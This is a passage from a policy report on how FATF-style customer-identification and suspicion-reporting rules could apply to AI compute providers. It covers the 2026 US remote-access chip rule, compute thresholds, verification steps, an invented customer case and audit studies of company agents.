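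A volume is significant if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres linked to share work and copy data are counted as a single whole, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several linked sites. The law firm advises operators of several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

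The licence requirement still applies to the chips after they are sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve Japanese customers and two years later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Many US export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American content. This rule does not, so the chips are still covered when they are built into a foreign-made server.

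Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries or Macau. This inquiry is wider than the test for a licence. A Dubai company does not need a licence merely because it has a Chinese minority shareholder, but the data centre must still find out about the shareholder. US export law also treats a company as knowing a fact if it was aware of a high probability that the fact was true or deliberately avoided finding out, so a provider that chose not to ask who owned a customer would have a poor defence.

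An exemption lets companies supply any amount of compute for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. To use the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is running as well as who owns the customer.

A data centre that was already serving such companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about whether these earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

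The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass the chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

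BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion of US export controls with import restrictions, licence requirements for their chip purchases or a lower standing in the export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals who take part in the evasion may lose access to US exports. The United States can impose these penalties without other governments' agreement, which an FATF listing requires.

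The threat had some immediate effect. Two days after the release, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country's data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, as Ang reported in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). It also said it was discussing the details with US officials.

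### A rule about rivalry

The rule's purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's official term for AI. The rule's sponsors did not present it as a defence against terrorists. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed it as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited for years and to "protect America's lead in the AI race". The rule appeared amid reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, some of which may have sent chips to China.

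BIS said that officials at the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written the rule. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. The Treasury, which also runs the US rules on bank customers and would advise on copying them for compute, has already worked on a compute rule.

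The text mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which advanced models could help an adversary's military and intelligence services to develop. But a data centre applies it by asking where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much compute the customer wants. A provider needs a licence to supply a Chinese carmaker with 1,000 H200 chips for designing batteries, but not to supply a doomsday cult in Europe with the same chips for designing a pathogen. It also doesn't need a licence for a Chinese customer who stays below the compute threshold, whatever the purpose.

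Even so, a provider can't rule out a Chinese parent company without learning who owns each of its large customers. Data centres that depend on American chips will therefore need staff, contracts and ownership databases within months to find this out, and they could later use them to check customers for other things.

### Duties in Europe and China

European law regulates cloud companies but does not generally require them to identify their customers. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, treats cloud computing as hosting. A hosting company that learns of information pointing to a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police. This resembles a bank's duty to report suspicion, but the company does not have to look for suspicious customers, and the act rules out any general obligation to monitor. The EU's AI Act requires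 developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but places no matching duty on whoever rents them the chips. Britain's 2018 network security regulations require cloud companies to protect their systems and report serious incidents, but do not cover who their customers are.

China has gone further than any of them. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, forbids companies to provide cloud services to customers who do not supply a real identity. Its 2015 counter-terrorism law had already ordered internet companies, banks, hotels and car-rental firms to check their customers' identities and turn away anyone who refused. Neither law has a compute threshold or an exemption for citizens. An international standard requiring providers to identify their customers would therefore add little to what Chinese cloud companies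 already do at home. Beijing would be more likely to object to sharing the names abroad. Allison and Triolo thought it would accept customer checks more readily if they came from a group of countries than if they came from Washington.

### What an emergency rule could reuse

The quickest step after an attack would be to amend the November 2026 rule. BIS could require foreign data centres that use American chips to verify every customer above some threshold, not only those with ties to embargoed countries. It can put such a change into force within days, as it did with that rule. But its authority comes from the American chips, so it could not impose the duty on a data centre that uses only Huawei chips.

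The amendment also would not reach data centres inside the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country is not an export. An attacker renting chips in Virginia would remain unidentified. The 2024 proposal fits that case better, and the Department could publish it again, since it already has the comments from 2024. The obstacle is that the proposal exempts Americans. Emergency powers cover dealings with foreigners, so checks on American customers would probably need an act of Congress, as the bank checks did in 2001.

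Either text would also need a different threshold. The November figure is meant to catch a rival country's companies working on advanced models, but a small group fine-tuning a published model may need only a handful of chips.

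## Deciding which providers and which customers are covered

A rule on compute customers has to specify which businesses must check their customers and how large a customer must be before the duty applies. The FATF answered both questions for finance in 1990 and has revised its answers several times since, mostly because criminals turned to businesses the rules had left out.

### How the duty spread beyond banks

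The Forty Recommendations of 1990 applied to banks and, more loosely, to other financial firms. The 1996 revision named currency-exchange offices and recommended that countries consider covering some businesses outside finance. The reasoning, which has changed little since then, is that if banks ask for a passport and exchange offices don't, people with something to hide will use the exchange offices.

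Money remitters were added next, in October 2001. A remitter takes cash at one counter and pays it out at another, often abroad, and its customers need no account. The June 2003 revision added lawyers and accountants, who must check clients only for certain kinds of work, such as buying property, managing a client's money or setting up a company. It also added company agents, which form companies for clients, lend them an address or supply a director in name only. Before that, a bank that asked who owned a company could be given the name of another company, which an agent had recently formed without asking the client any questions.

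Lawyers resisted being covered because they owe their clients secrecy. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the country's anti-laundering law could not constitutionally apply to them as written. In 2022 the US Congress considered extending bank-style duties to lawyers and company agents but dropped the plan.

In June 2019, ten years after the first bitcoins, the FATF gave full customer-check duties to crypto exchanges and to firms that transfer or store crypto for others. It had earlier advised countries to concentrate on exchanges, where people swap crypto for ordinary money. Countries have been slow to apply the 2019 rules. When it announced its seventh progress report on the crypto standards in July 2026, the FATF (2026) again called on governments to close gaps. It also described a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least 4 billion dollars between 2021 and 2025, serving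 fraud gangs and North Korean hackers through the same network.

A compute rule could define providers by what they do, as the FATF does. The FATF lists activities, such as accepting deposits or transferring money for customers, and covers any business that carries them out, whatever the business calls itself. The equivalent for compute would be any business that gives others remote use of AI chips. This wording would cover a bitcoin miner that starts renting out AI chips, which a list of cloud companies would miss. It would not reach a person who runs a model on their own chips, because no firm is involved that could check them. The FATF's definitions have the same limit when a person sends crypto directly from one private wallet to another.

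### The money thresholds and the reason for them

A bank has to identify everyone who opens an account, however little they deposit. The FATF's thresholds apply to people who walk in for a single transaction:

- 15,000 dollars or euros for most one-off transactions, counting several together if they appear linked;
- 3,000 for casino customers;
- 1,000 for wire transfers and one-off crypto transactions.

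If the firm suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, it has to check the customer whatever the amount.

Thresholds exist because there are so many small transactions and each check costs about the same. The FATF wants the threshold for transfers kept low, since small transfers can pay for terrorism, but it also tells countries to consider the risk of driving people to unregulated channels or shutting poor people out of banking. The 1,000 dollars that the attacker in Lebanon raised by selling his furniture would have been exactly at the FATF's threshold. The United States has long applied its own rule only to transfers of 3,000 dollars or more.

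The FATF kept the 1,000 threshold when it revised the transfer rules in June 2025. By the end of 2030, cross-border payments between individuals above that amount will have to carry standard details, including name, address and date of birth, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates Travel Rule*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the recipient's bank should use the information it receives about the intended recipient in its own monitoring. Payments above the threshold therefore create work for both the sender's and the recipient's banks.

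### Who could carry the duty for compute

Chip makers are the smallest group, since Nvidia and a handful of rivals design most of the chips in question. They know who placed an order, how many chips it covered and where the first shipment went. After that they lose track of the chips, as Heim and Egan (2023) observed in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department. They can refuse an order but normally can't see who resells the chips or what anyone computes on them.

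Trade statistics suggest that many restricted AI chips reach China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China counts servers by where they were made and Taiwan by where they were shipped, and some of the servers are ordinary ones. But the average price is 350,000 to 450,000 dollars per server, from which they infer that many contain AI chips. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023.

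Chip makers are better at putting pressure on the businesses below them in the supply chain. In early November 2026 Nvidia told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their revenue had to come from outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. After the US rule of 16 November it warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales (2026), *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. It also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Stopping shipments to a country cuts off honest data centres too, but a seller that doesn't know the end users has few milder options.

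Some data-centre operators are landlords that supply space, electricity and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. They know who their tenants are and how much electricity they use, and their buildings can't easily move to another country. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and no published study measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Rules could reasonably require landlords to identify their tenants and report how many AI chips those tenants install, but landlords have no contact with the tenants' customers.

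Cloud firms know much more than chip sellers about how customers use chips, because they record each customer's power and bandwidth use as well as the chip-hours they bill for. Researchers have trained software on such signals that recognised AI training 95 per cent of the time across ten kinds of model. Ansari cautions that nobody has systematically tested these tools against customers who disguise their work. Cloud firms can also act on what they find by cutting off a customer at any moment, while a chip seller can't take back a delivered chip. The main objection is competitive. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to less regulated countries and cloud firms might shift business to foreign subsidiaries. That risk supports adopting a common international standard as much as it counts against the duty.

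Resellers and rental marketplaces deal most directly with the small customers that a counter-terrorism rule would target. Many resellers are small, earn little on each customer and have no compliance staff, as was true of remitters in 2001. The FATF responded by requiring each remitter either to register its agents with the state or to keep a current list of them for the authorities. Large cloud firms could keep a similar list of their resellers. On a marketplace, the owner of the machine may be a private person with a few spare chips who never learns the renter's name. The marketplace holds both accounts and takes the payment, so it is more practical to make the marketplace responsible for checking customers.

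Companies that sell access to models see users' questions and the model's answers, which chip owners normally don't, so they could notice someone asking how to culture a pathogen. But even leaving open-weight models aside, many of their customers are businesses that build the model into their own apps, and the model company doesn't know who uses those apps.

Banking practice suggests putting the main duty to check customers on whichever firm deals directly with the user, and requiring that firm's suppliers to drop it if it doesn't check. The 2024 US proposal would have done this for foreign resellers of American cloud services. For most rented chips, the firm dealing with the user would be a cloud company, a reseller or a marketplace. For ready-made models, it would be the model company.

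### Identity checks by model companies in 2026

Model companies began checking some users without a terrorist attack prompting them. OpenAI started with businesses and programmers who connect their own software to its models. Since April 2025, they have had to verify an organisation with a physical government identity document before using the most advanced models, according to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open many accounts.

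In January 2026 OpenAI added a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from the account's age, the hours and pattern of use, and the age the user gave. If the system classifies a user as a minor, it restricts the account until the user proves they are an adult with a live selfie, an identity document or both. In June users began posting screenshots of ChatGPT asking for a document and a video selfie. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), OpenAI itself learns only that the person is an adult.

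Anthropic, which makes Claude, added identity checks to its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. A spokesperson said the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes a wider scope of "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and other safety and compliance measures. An outside firm, Persona, examines a physical photo document and may ask for a live selfie, which usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many people it checks. Its monthly users number in the tens of millions by outside estimates, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026).

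Neither company checks everyone, and business customers fall outside the consumer policies. 虎嗅网 attributes the checks to laws protecting minors, the need to know who is responsible when an AI agent acts for someone, and export controls. An age check can discard the name on a document, but investigators would want that name after an attack. Even so, the companies now have the software, the suppliers and some experience of users' reactions. Commenters on the ChatGPT screenshots compared the process to opening a bank account, and some said they would switch to running models on their own computers. Critics of Persona object to how long it keeps data and to its ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

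Another way to decide which customers to check is by the model they want, regardless of how much they use it, as OpenAI's rule for developers does. A single question to a very capable model may matter more than a million questions to a weak one. Cloud firms could similarly ask for identification before renting out their newest chips, but an attacker could usually manage with older ones.

### Four ways to draw the line

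Total processing performance (TPP), the combined power of a customer's chips, is the simplest measure to verify because a provider can count the chips it has assigned to that customer. But it doesn't account for how long the customer uses them. A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for one day crosses a 12,000,000 TPP threshold, while one who rents 700 for a year stays under it despite doing about fifty times as much computation.

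US regulators have set several thresholds in TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government later dropped, let most buyers import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s), which regulators considered too little to pose a significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. A law-firm summary on JD Supra explains that for some shipments to close allies above 253,000,000 TPP (about 16,000 H100s), the US government had to receive the buyer's written assurances before the first export. The November 2026 rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP is less than half the 2025 low-risk amount, though it applies to access by companies whose parents are in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on this limit and on the method of adding up linked data centres,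 so the figure may change.

Counting total operations accounts for time and gives a better indication of how capable a newly trained model might be. Heim and Egan supported a starting threshold of 10^26 operations because it excluded every model that existed in 2023 and would cover the next generation. For smaller customers, they proposed only that cloud firms report every six months how much compute each region had bought. Those totals could reveal a surge in Chinese demand but would not identify an individual attacker.

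A provider can't know the total until the work is nearly done, so it would have to act on forecasts or on warnings at fixed fractions of the limit. A fixed threshold also catches more developers every year, because the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, as Ansari notes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants the threshold to rise so that it covers only the few largest projects, which he expects to come from five to ten companies. A rising threshold suits his aim of supervising the most advanced developers, but it is poorly suited to finding terrorists. Governments already know who those companies are, and a model that led the world three years ago doesn't become less useful to an attacker when better ones appear.

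A spending threshold in dollars would be the closest equivalent to the FATF's threshold of 15,000 dollars or euros. Every provider knows what it charges, and customers don't need to understand chips. But prices vary between providers, fall as chips age and drop to zero in free trials, so the same sum buys very different amounts of compute.

**Customer type.** Banks may do less checking on low-risk customers, such as companies listed on a stock exchange, and must do more on high-risk ones, such as foreign politicians. Compute rules can sort customers by country, as the November rule does, or by what they intend to run. Either method requires a basic check of every customer, as the 2024 proposal's exemption for Americans did.

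### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

If governments adopted the November figure of 12,000,000 TPP as the point at which a provider must verify any customer, about 760 H100s or 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200s would reach it. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200 performs up to 2,500 trillion, for a TPP of up to 40,000.

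Either group of chips can perform the same number of 16-bit operations:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

7.5 × 10^17 × 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations

That is the theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent of it, a plausible rate for training, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which dates from 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly nine times as many.

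The size of smaller jobs follows from a rule of thumb. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, and answering takes about two. Take an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tune it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4.2 × 10^18 operations

The table compares this job with others on the largest group of chips that stays within the threshold and on a single server with eight H100s, which is about 1 per cent of the threshold. The table assumes that chips reach 40 per cent of their maximum in training and 10 per cent when answering queries.

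| Job | Operations | At 12,000,000 TPP | On eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at the 10^26 threshold | 10^26 | about 10½ years | about 1,000 years |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | about 2 years | about 200 years |
| Training GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10^21 | under 2 hours | about a week |
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10^18 | 14 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 10,000 long answers from that model | 1.4 × 10^18 | 19 seconds | 30 minutes |

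A real fine-tuning job takes longer than this because of loading, testing and failed attempts, and it may involve far more data, but it would still fit on eight chips. Eight H200s could also run a private copy of a much larger model, since their memory can hold 700 billion parameters stored at one byte each.

At the same assumed speed, 12,000,000 TPP could generate about 46 million 1,000-token answers a day from the 70-billion-parameter model. A popular chatbot company and a developer training a mid-sized model would both have to prove their identities. Someone removing the safety refusals from a published model would need only a hundredth of the threshold for less than an hour.

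Spending thresholds borrowed from finance are no better. At an illustrative price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, a server with eight H100s costs 16 dollars an hour. A customer could rent it for 62 hours without a check under the FATF's 1,000-dollar threshold, and for 39 days under its 15,000-dollar threshold.

### What a lower line would cost

A provider with a given number of chips can have only so many customers above a given line at one time. The upper limit is the size of its fleet divided by the threshold. For a provider that rents out 100,000 H100s, the limits are:

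| Check customers who rent at least | Most customers above the line at once |
|---|---|
| 760 chips | 131 |
| 100 chips | 1,000 |
| 8 chips | 12,500 |
| 1 chip | 100,000 |

The actual number of customers at any one time would be lower, because a few large customers take much of the capacity. The total over a year could be much higher, because small customers come and go. If customers using eight chips each stayed a week on average, there could be up to 650,000 of them in a year.

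The staff time needed depends on what the check involves. If tracing a company's owners took an employee two hours, checking 131 customers would take one person less than seven working weeks, and checking 12,500 would occupy about fourteen people for a year. An automated check of a passport and a selfie takes minutes of the customer's time and almost none of the provider's. A low threshold for coverage is therefore practical only with a light check, which establishes little beyond a name.

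Banks ask every customer for identification at the start and ask for more information as the amounts or risks grow. A compute provider could do the same by requiring an identity document from anyone renting a data-centre AI chip, looking into who owns customers that rent perhaps 100 chips or more, and asking the largest customers what they will use the chips for. Nearly all of the lowest group would be students, researchers and small companies. For a 16-dollar rental, the document check might cost the provider more than the rental earns, and some customers would go to a marketplace in a country without the rule.

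## Checking a customer and reporting suspicion

Recommendation 10 of the FATF's current standards sets out the steps of customer due diligence, from identifying a customer to refusing one the bank can't check. Egan and Heim adapted these steps for compute providers in 2023. A year later, Heim and colleagues examined which steps a provider could carry out with information it already has.

| Step | A bank under Recommendation 10 | A compute provider under the proposals |
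|---|---|---|
| Identify | Takes the customer's name and, for a company, its legal form, address and governing documents | Takes the same details, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers |
| Verify | Checks the details against reliable documents or data from an independent source | Checks them against government registers at home and abroad |
| Find the beneficial owner | Finds the person who owns or controls the customer | Takes each owner's name, aliases, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number |
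| Learn the purpose | Asks what the account is for | Takes a short statement of what the computing is for and asks who else will use the chips |
| Grade the risk | Does more for riskier customers and may do less for safe ones | Compares the customer with a high-risk profile that the government defines |
| Watch | Compares transactions with what it knows of the customer | Compares chips, hours and network traffic with the stated purpose |
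| Refuse or report | Turns away a customer it can't check and considers a report to the state | Refuses or cuts off the customer, reports matches with the profile and keeps a record |

To identify a company's beneficial owner, the bank first looks for a person with a controlling share, for which the FATF gives 25 per cent as an example. If nobody holds that much, it looks for control by other means, such as a right to appoint the directors. If that fails, it records the company's senior manager. When five partners hold 20 per cent each, the bank can therefore end up with only a manager's name.

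The FATF lets a bank finish verifying a customer after opening the account if waiting would interrupt normal business and the bank controls the risk in the meantime. A compute provider could similarly start a new customer on a few chips while it finishes verification.

Egan and Heim expected providers to obtain identity and ownership documents easily, because companies already have to give them to their banks. Learning the customer's purpose and monitoring the account are harder. Banks can use payment details to notice activity that doesn't fit a customer's trade, but compute providers have no equivalent, so the customer's declaration is often the only evidence of what the chips were computing.

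Egan and Heim designed their full procedure for companies training models on the scale of GPT-4, and accepted that it would miss smaller models that malicious people might use. They also suggested a light identity check for all cloud customers, with the full procedure only for the largest.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. Every provider had the customer's name, payment details and IP addresses. Customers can fake much of this information, but they can hardly falsify the billing records of the chips and hours they used.

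Besides power and network use, some providers record how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer can disguise these signals, for instance by adding pointless calculations, but this slows the real work. Providers don't normally collect the customer's code, data or model settings, and they design their services so that staff can't inspect this material.

A provider can often recognise a large training job from these signals. The chips run at a steady, high rate for weeks and exchange data with one another in regular patterns, while little traffic enters or leaves the data centre. Answering users' questions produces a more variable load and constant outside traffic.

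Software recognised AI training 95 per cent of the time in tests, but it would probably do worse in practice. Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. Even a 5 per cent error rate would put 625 innocent customers out of 12,500 under suspicion if each error led to a report.

Heim and colleagues therefore propose combining the software with questions to the customer. A provider would verify the customer, take a declaration of what the customer intends to run, compare the declaration with the pattern of use and ask for an explanation if they differed. This can expose a customer who declares a chatbot service and then trains a model for two months, but it can't distinguish a model that designs medicines from one that designs toxins, because both can have the same pattern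 of use.

Confidential computing might narrow that gap. Some newer processors can run a customer's program in a sealed area that the data-centre owner cannot read. The chip can sign a statement about the program, which could let the customer prove, for example, that a training run had not included a certain dataset. As of 2024, these methods were unproven in commercial use. The sealed area also prevents the provider from inspecting the program even when it has a good reason to.

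### An invented customer file

Quillmere Ltd, a fictional company, registered in Britain seven weeks ago. It asks a mid-sized cloud firm for 500 H100 chips for three months to train a model that will design enzymes for laundry detergents. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, the order is worth about 2.2 million dollars. It amounts to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit in the US rule of November 2026, and provides about a thirteenth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Egan and Heim's full procedure would not apply to it either. But suppose the provider's country requires it to find the owners of any customer renting at least 100 chips.

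The provider asks for proof of registration, a tax number, the names and identity documents of directors and owners, a statement of purpose and the source of the money. Quillmere replies the same day. Its only director's face matches his passport and his name is on no sanctions list, but the rest of the file is less clear.

| What the provider finds | Innocent explanation | What it asks for next |
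|---|---|---|
| The company has no website and no earlier customers | Founders often register a company only when they have raised money | A staff list and evidence of their earlier work |
| It shares its address with 400 other companies | Company agents sell cheap postal addresses | The place where the staff work |
| A foreign holding company owns all the shares, and its only director works for a company agent | Investors often hold shares this way | The name and identity document of the person in control |
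| A third company will pay the whole bill in advance | An investor may pay suppliers directly | The investment contract and the payer's owner |
| It wants machines that hide its work from the provider | Enzyme designs are valuable | A statement on whether the training data include toxins or pathogens |

Quillmere's director answers most of these questions well. Two employees have published research on enzymes, and the investment contract names the company that will pay. But he won't say who controls the holding company, because he has promised the owner confidentiality. Under Recommendation 10, a bank would have to refuse the customer, and the provider also refuses. It offers to reopen the file if Quillmere supplies the name, and it keeps a record of the refusal.

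The provider refused the order because it could not identify the company's owner. The other findings would not have justified a refusal, and an honest start-up that wanted to hide its plans from competitors could have produced the same file. If the director had named a friend with a clean record as the owner, the provider would probably have approved the order. Over the next three months it would have seen 500 chips training a model, as expected, whether the model designed enzymes or toxins.

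### When researchers posed as customers

Quillmere's provider couldn't find the owner from the company register, and the agent that formed the holding company may never have asked who the owner was. Under FATF standards, authorities must be able to find the real owner of any company, which in practice usually depends on the agents that form companies. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these agents check their customers. Around 2011, they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to form a company, with lower taxes, limited liability and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the agent would need.

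The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email to the agents. In the control version, the consultants lived in small, rich countries such as Denmark and New Zealand. In another, they worked in government procurement in countries known for corruption. In a third, they were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a profile the researchers expected agents to see as a terrorist-financing risk. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

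Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for certified photo identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity document at all. Getting an offer of an anonymous company took an average of 11 or 12 emails, whether the consultant was from Denmark or worked in procurement in a corrupt country. With the terrorist-financing profile, it took about 18, largely because fewer agents replied. One who did reply offered anonymous registration, writing, "We can do that for an extra $25." Reminding agents of the rules, or of the penalties for breaking them, made them no more likely to comply.

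Anonymous companies were easier to get in rich countries than in the tax havens those countries had long criticised. To get one, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 agents in tax havens, about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in OECD countries. The results were especially poor in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Most US agents ignored the emails, but 274 of the 660 replies offered a company without requiring any identity document. In the separate US sample of 1,722 firms, only 10 asked for notarised documents. Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming, which market companies to foreigners, were among the worst states.

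The emails recorded offers rather than completed sales, so some agents may have asked for documents later. The researchers found most agents through Google searches because many countries had no official list. These limits affect the exact percentages more than the ranking of countries, since the researchers used the same method everywhere.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, reported a second round from 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their ownership rules. The share of emails that produced an offer without documents rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, and the share that were answered with a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The researchers put little weight on the decline because the two rounds covered different sets of agents, but they found no sign of improvement.

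They also compared the first round with a database of each country's laws. Agents in countries with stricter laws were more compliant, but differences in the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in compliance. Among major countries, the United States had the agents who fell furthest short of their country's laws.

The clearest lesson for compute is that a law telling cloud resellers to check their customers would probably have little effect if no official inspected them. Several countries that regulated company agents had near-perfect records in the first round, while the United States, which did not license them, did badly. Regulators could test providers as the researchers did, by sending invented customers and counting how many obtain chips without proper checks. Such tests would be cheap, and would measure what providers do rather than what they write in their compliance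 manuals. There are also fewer data centres to inspect than company agents, although the marketplaces where strangers rent out spare machines would be as hard to list as the agents were.

Public registers of owners do not remove the need for these checks. Britain's register once accepted an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven", because people did not have to prove what they entered. Britain began requiring directors to verify their identities in November 2025. In the United States, Egan and Heim had hoped that a new federal register starting in 2024 would help expose shell companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed there from it.

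### Reporting suspicion to the state

A bank that suspects money laundering or terrorist financing must promptly send a suspicious transaction report to a financial intelligence unit, a state office that collects and analyses these reports and passes useful ones to the police. The American unit is FinCEN, part of the Treasury. Financial intelligence units exchange information across borders through the Egmont Group, which had 166 members in 2023.

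Suspicion requires less than proof. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) quotes a British judge who described it as "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking". The bank doesn't have to know which crime the customer may have committed, and the law protects staff who report in good faith. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, because the customer could then move the money. If a bank thinks that more identity questions would alert a suspect, the FATF allows it to stop asking and file the report.

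US firms filed about 4.6 million suspicion reports in fiscal year 2023, and Britain's financial intelligence unit received about 860,000 in the year to March 2023. US banks also reported more than 20 million cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, as they must even when they suspect nothing. The US budget for 2024 provided for about 350 FinCEN staff, each of whom would have had to read more than 50 suspicion reports every working day to cover them all. Most reports therefore go into a database for investigators to search.

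Investigators act on only a small share of these reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that about one in ten in the EU led to further investigation, a proportion that had not changed since 2006. Fewer than one in a hundred concerned terrorist financing. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million computer alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. Law enforcement followed up on 4 per cent of the typical bank's reports. That figure understates how useful the reports are, since an investigator can find one in the database without contacting the bank. But banks have good reason to report doubtful cases, because they risk fines for reporting too little and almost nothing for reporting too much.

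Compute has no equivalent of these units. The abandoned 2024 US proposal would have required reports on very large training runs, but size would have triggered them, just as it triggers automatic cash reports. The EU requires hosting companies to alert the police only when they learn of a threat to someone's life or safety. Quillmere's provider has no duty to report Quillmere's unexplained owner, and no office has the job of comparing such a report with those from other providers.

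Providers also have no agreed list of warning signs. Egan and Heim suggested several, including unclear funding, links to a country of concern and a request for far more compute than leading models need. Most of these would point to a hostile state or a sanctioned company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusual amount of compute. But biologists have many legitimate reasons to train models, and a skilled attacker could set up a company whose stated business fits the order.

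Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider whether a provider could detect misuse from patterns of inference, such as an AI system searching large amounts of software for security flaws. They doubt that such use would stand out from ordinary heavy use, and see more promise in combining signals. If a customer's use rose sharply and privacy-preserving software also detected possible work on pathogens, the provider might have grounds to inspect selected records, unless the customer was verified and had a legitimate reason for that work. This could work when the cloud firm runs a ready-made model for its customers. With rented chips, the provider would need to see into the customer's programs.

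Banks learned their warning signs from decades of convictions and investigations, but no comparable set of cases exists for terrorists who rented chips. Early reports from compute providers would therefore be based mostly on guesses. The unit receiving them would do better to limit them to facts that a provider can establish, such as a forged document, a false statement about ownership, or use that contradicts what the customer declared.

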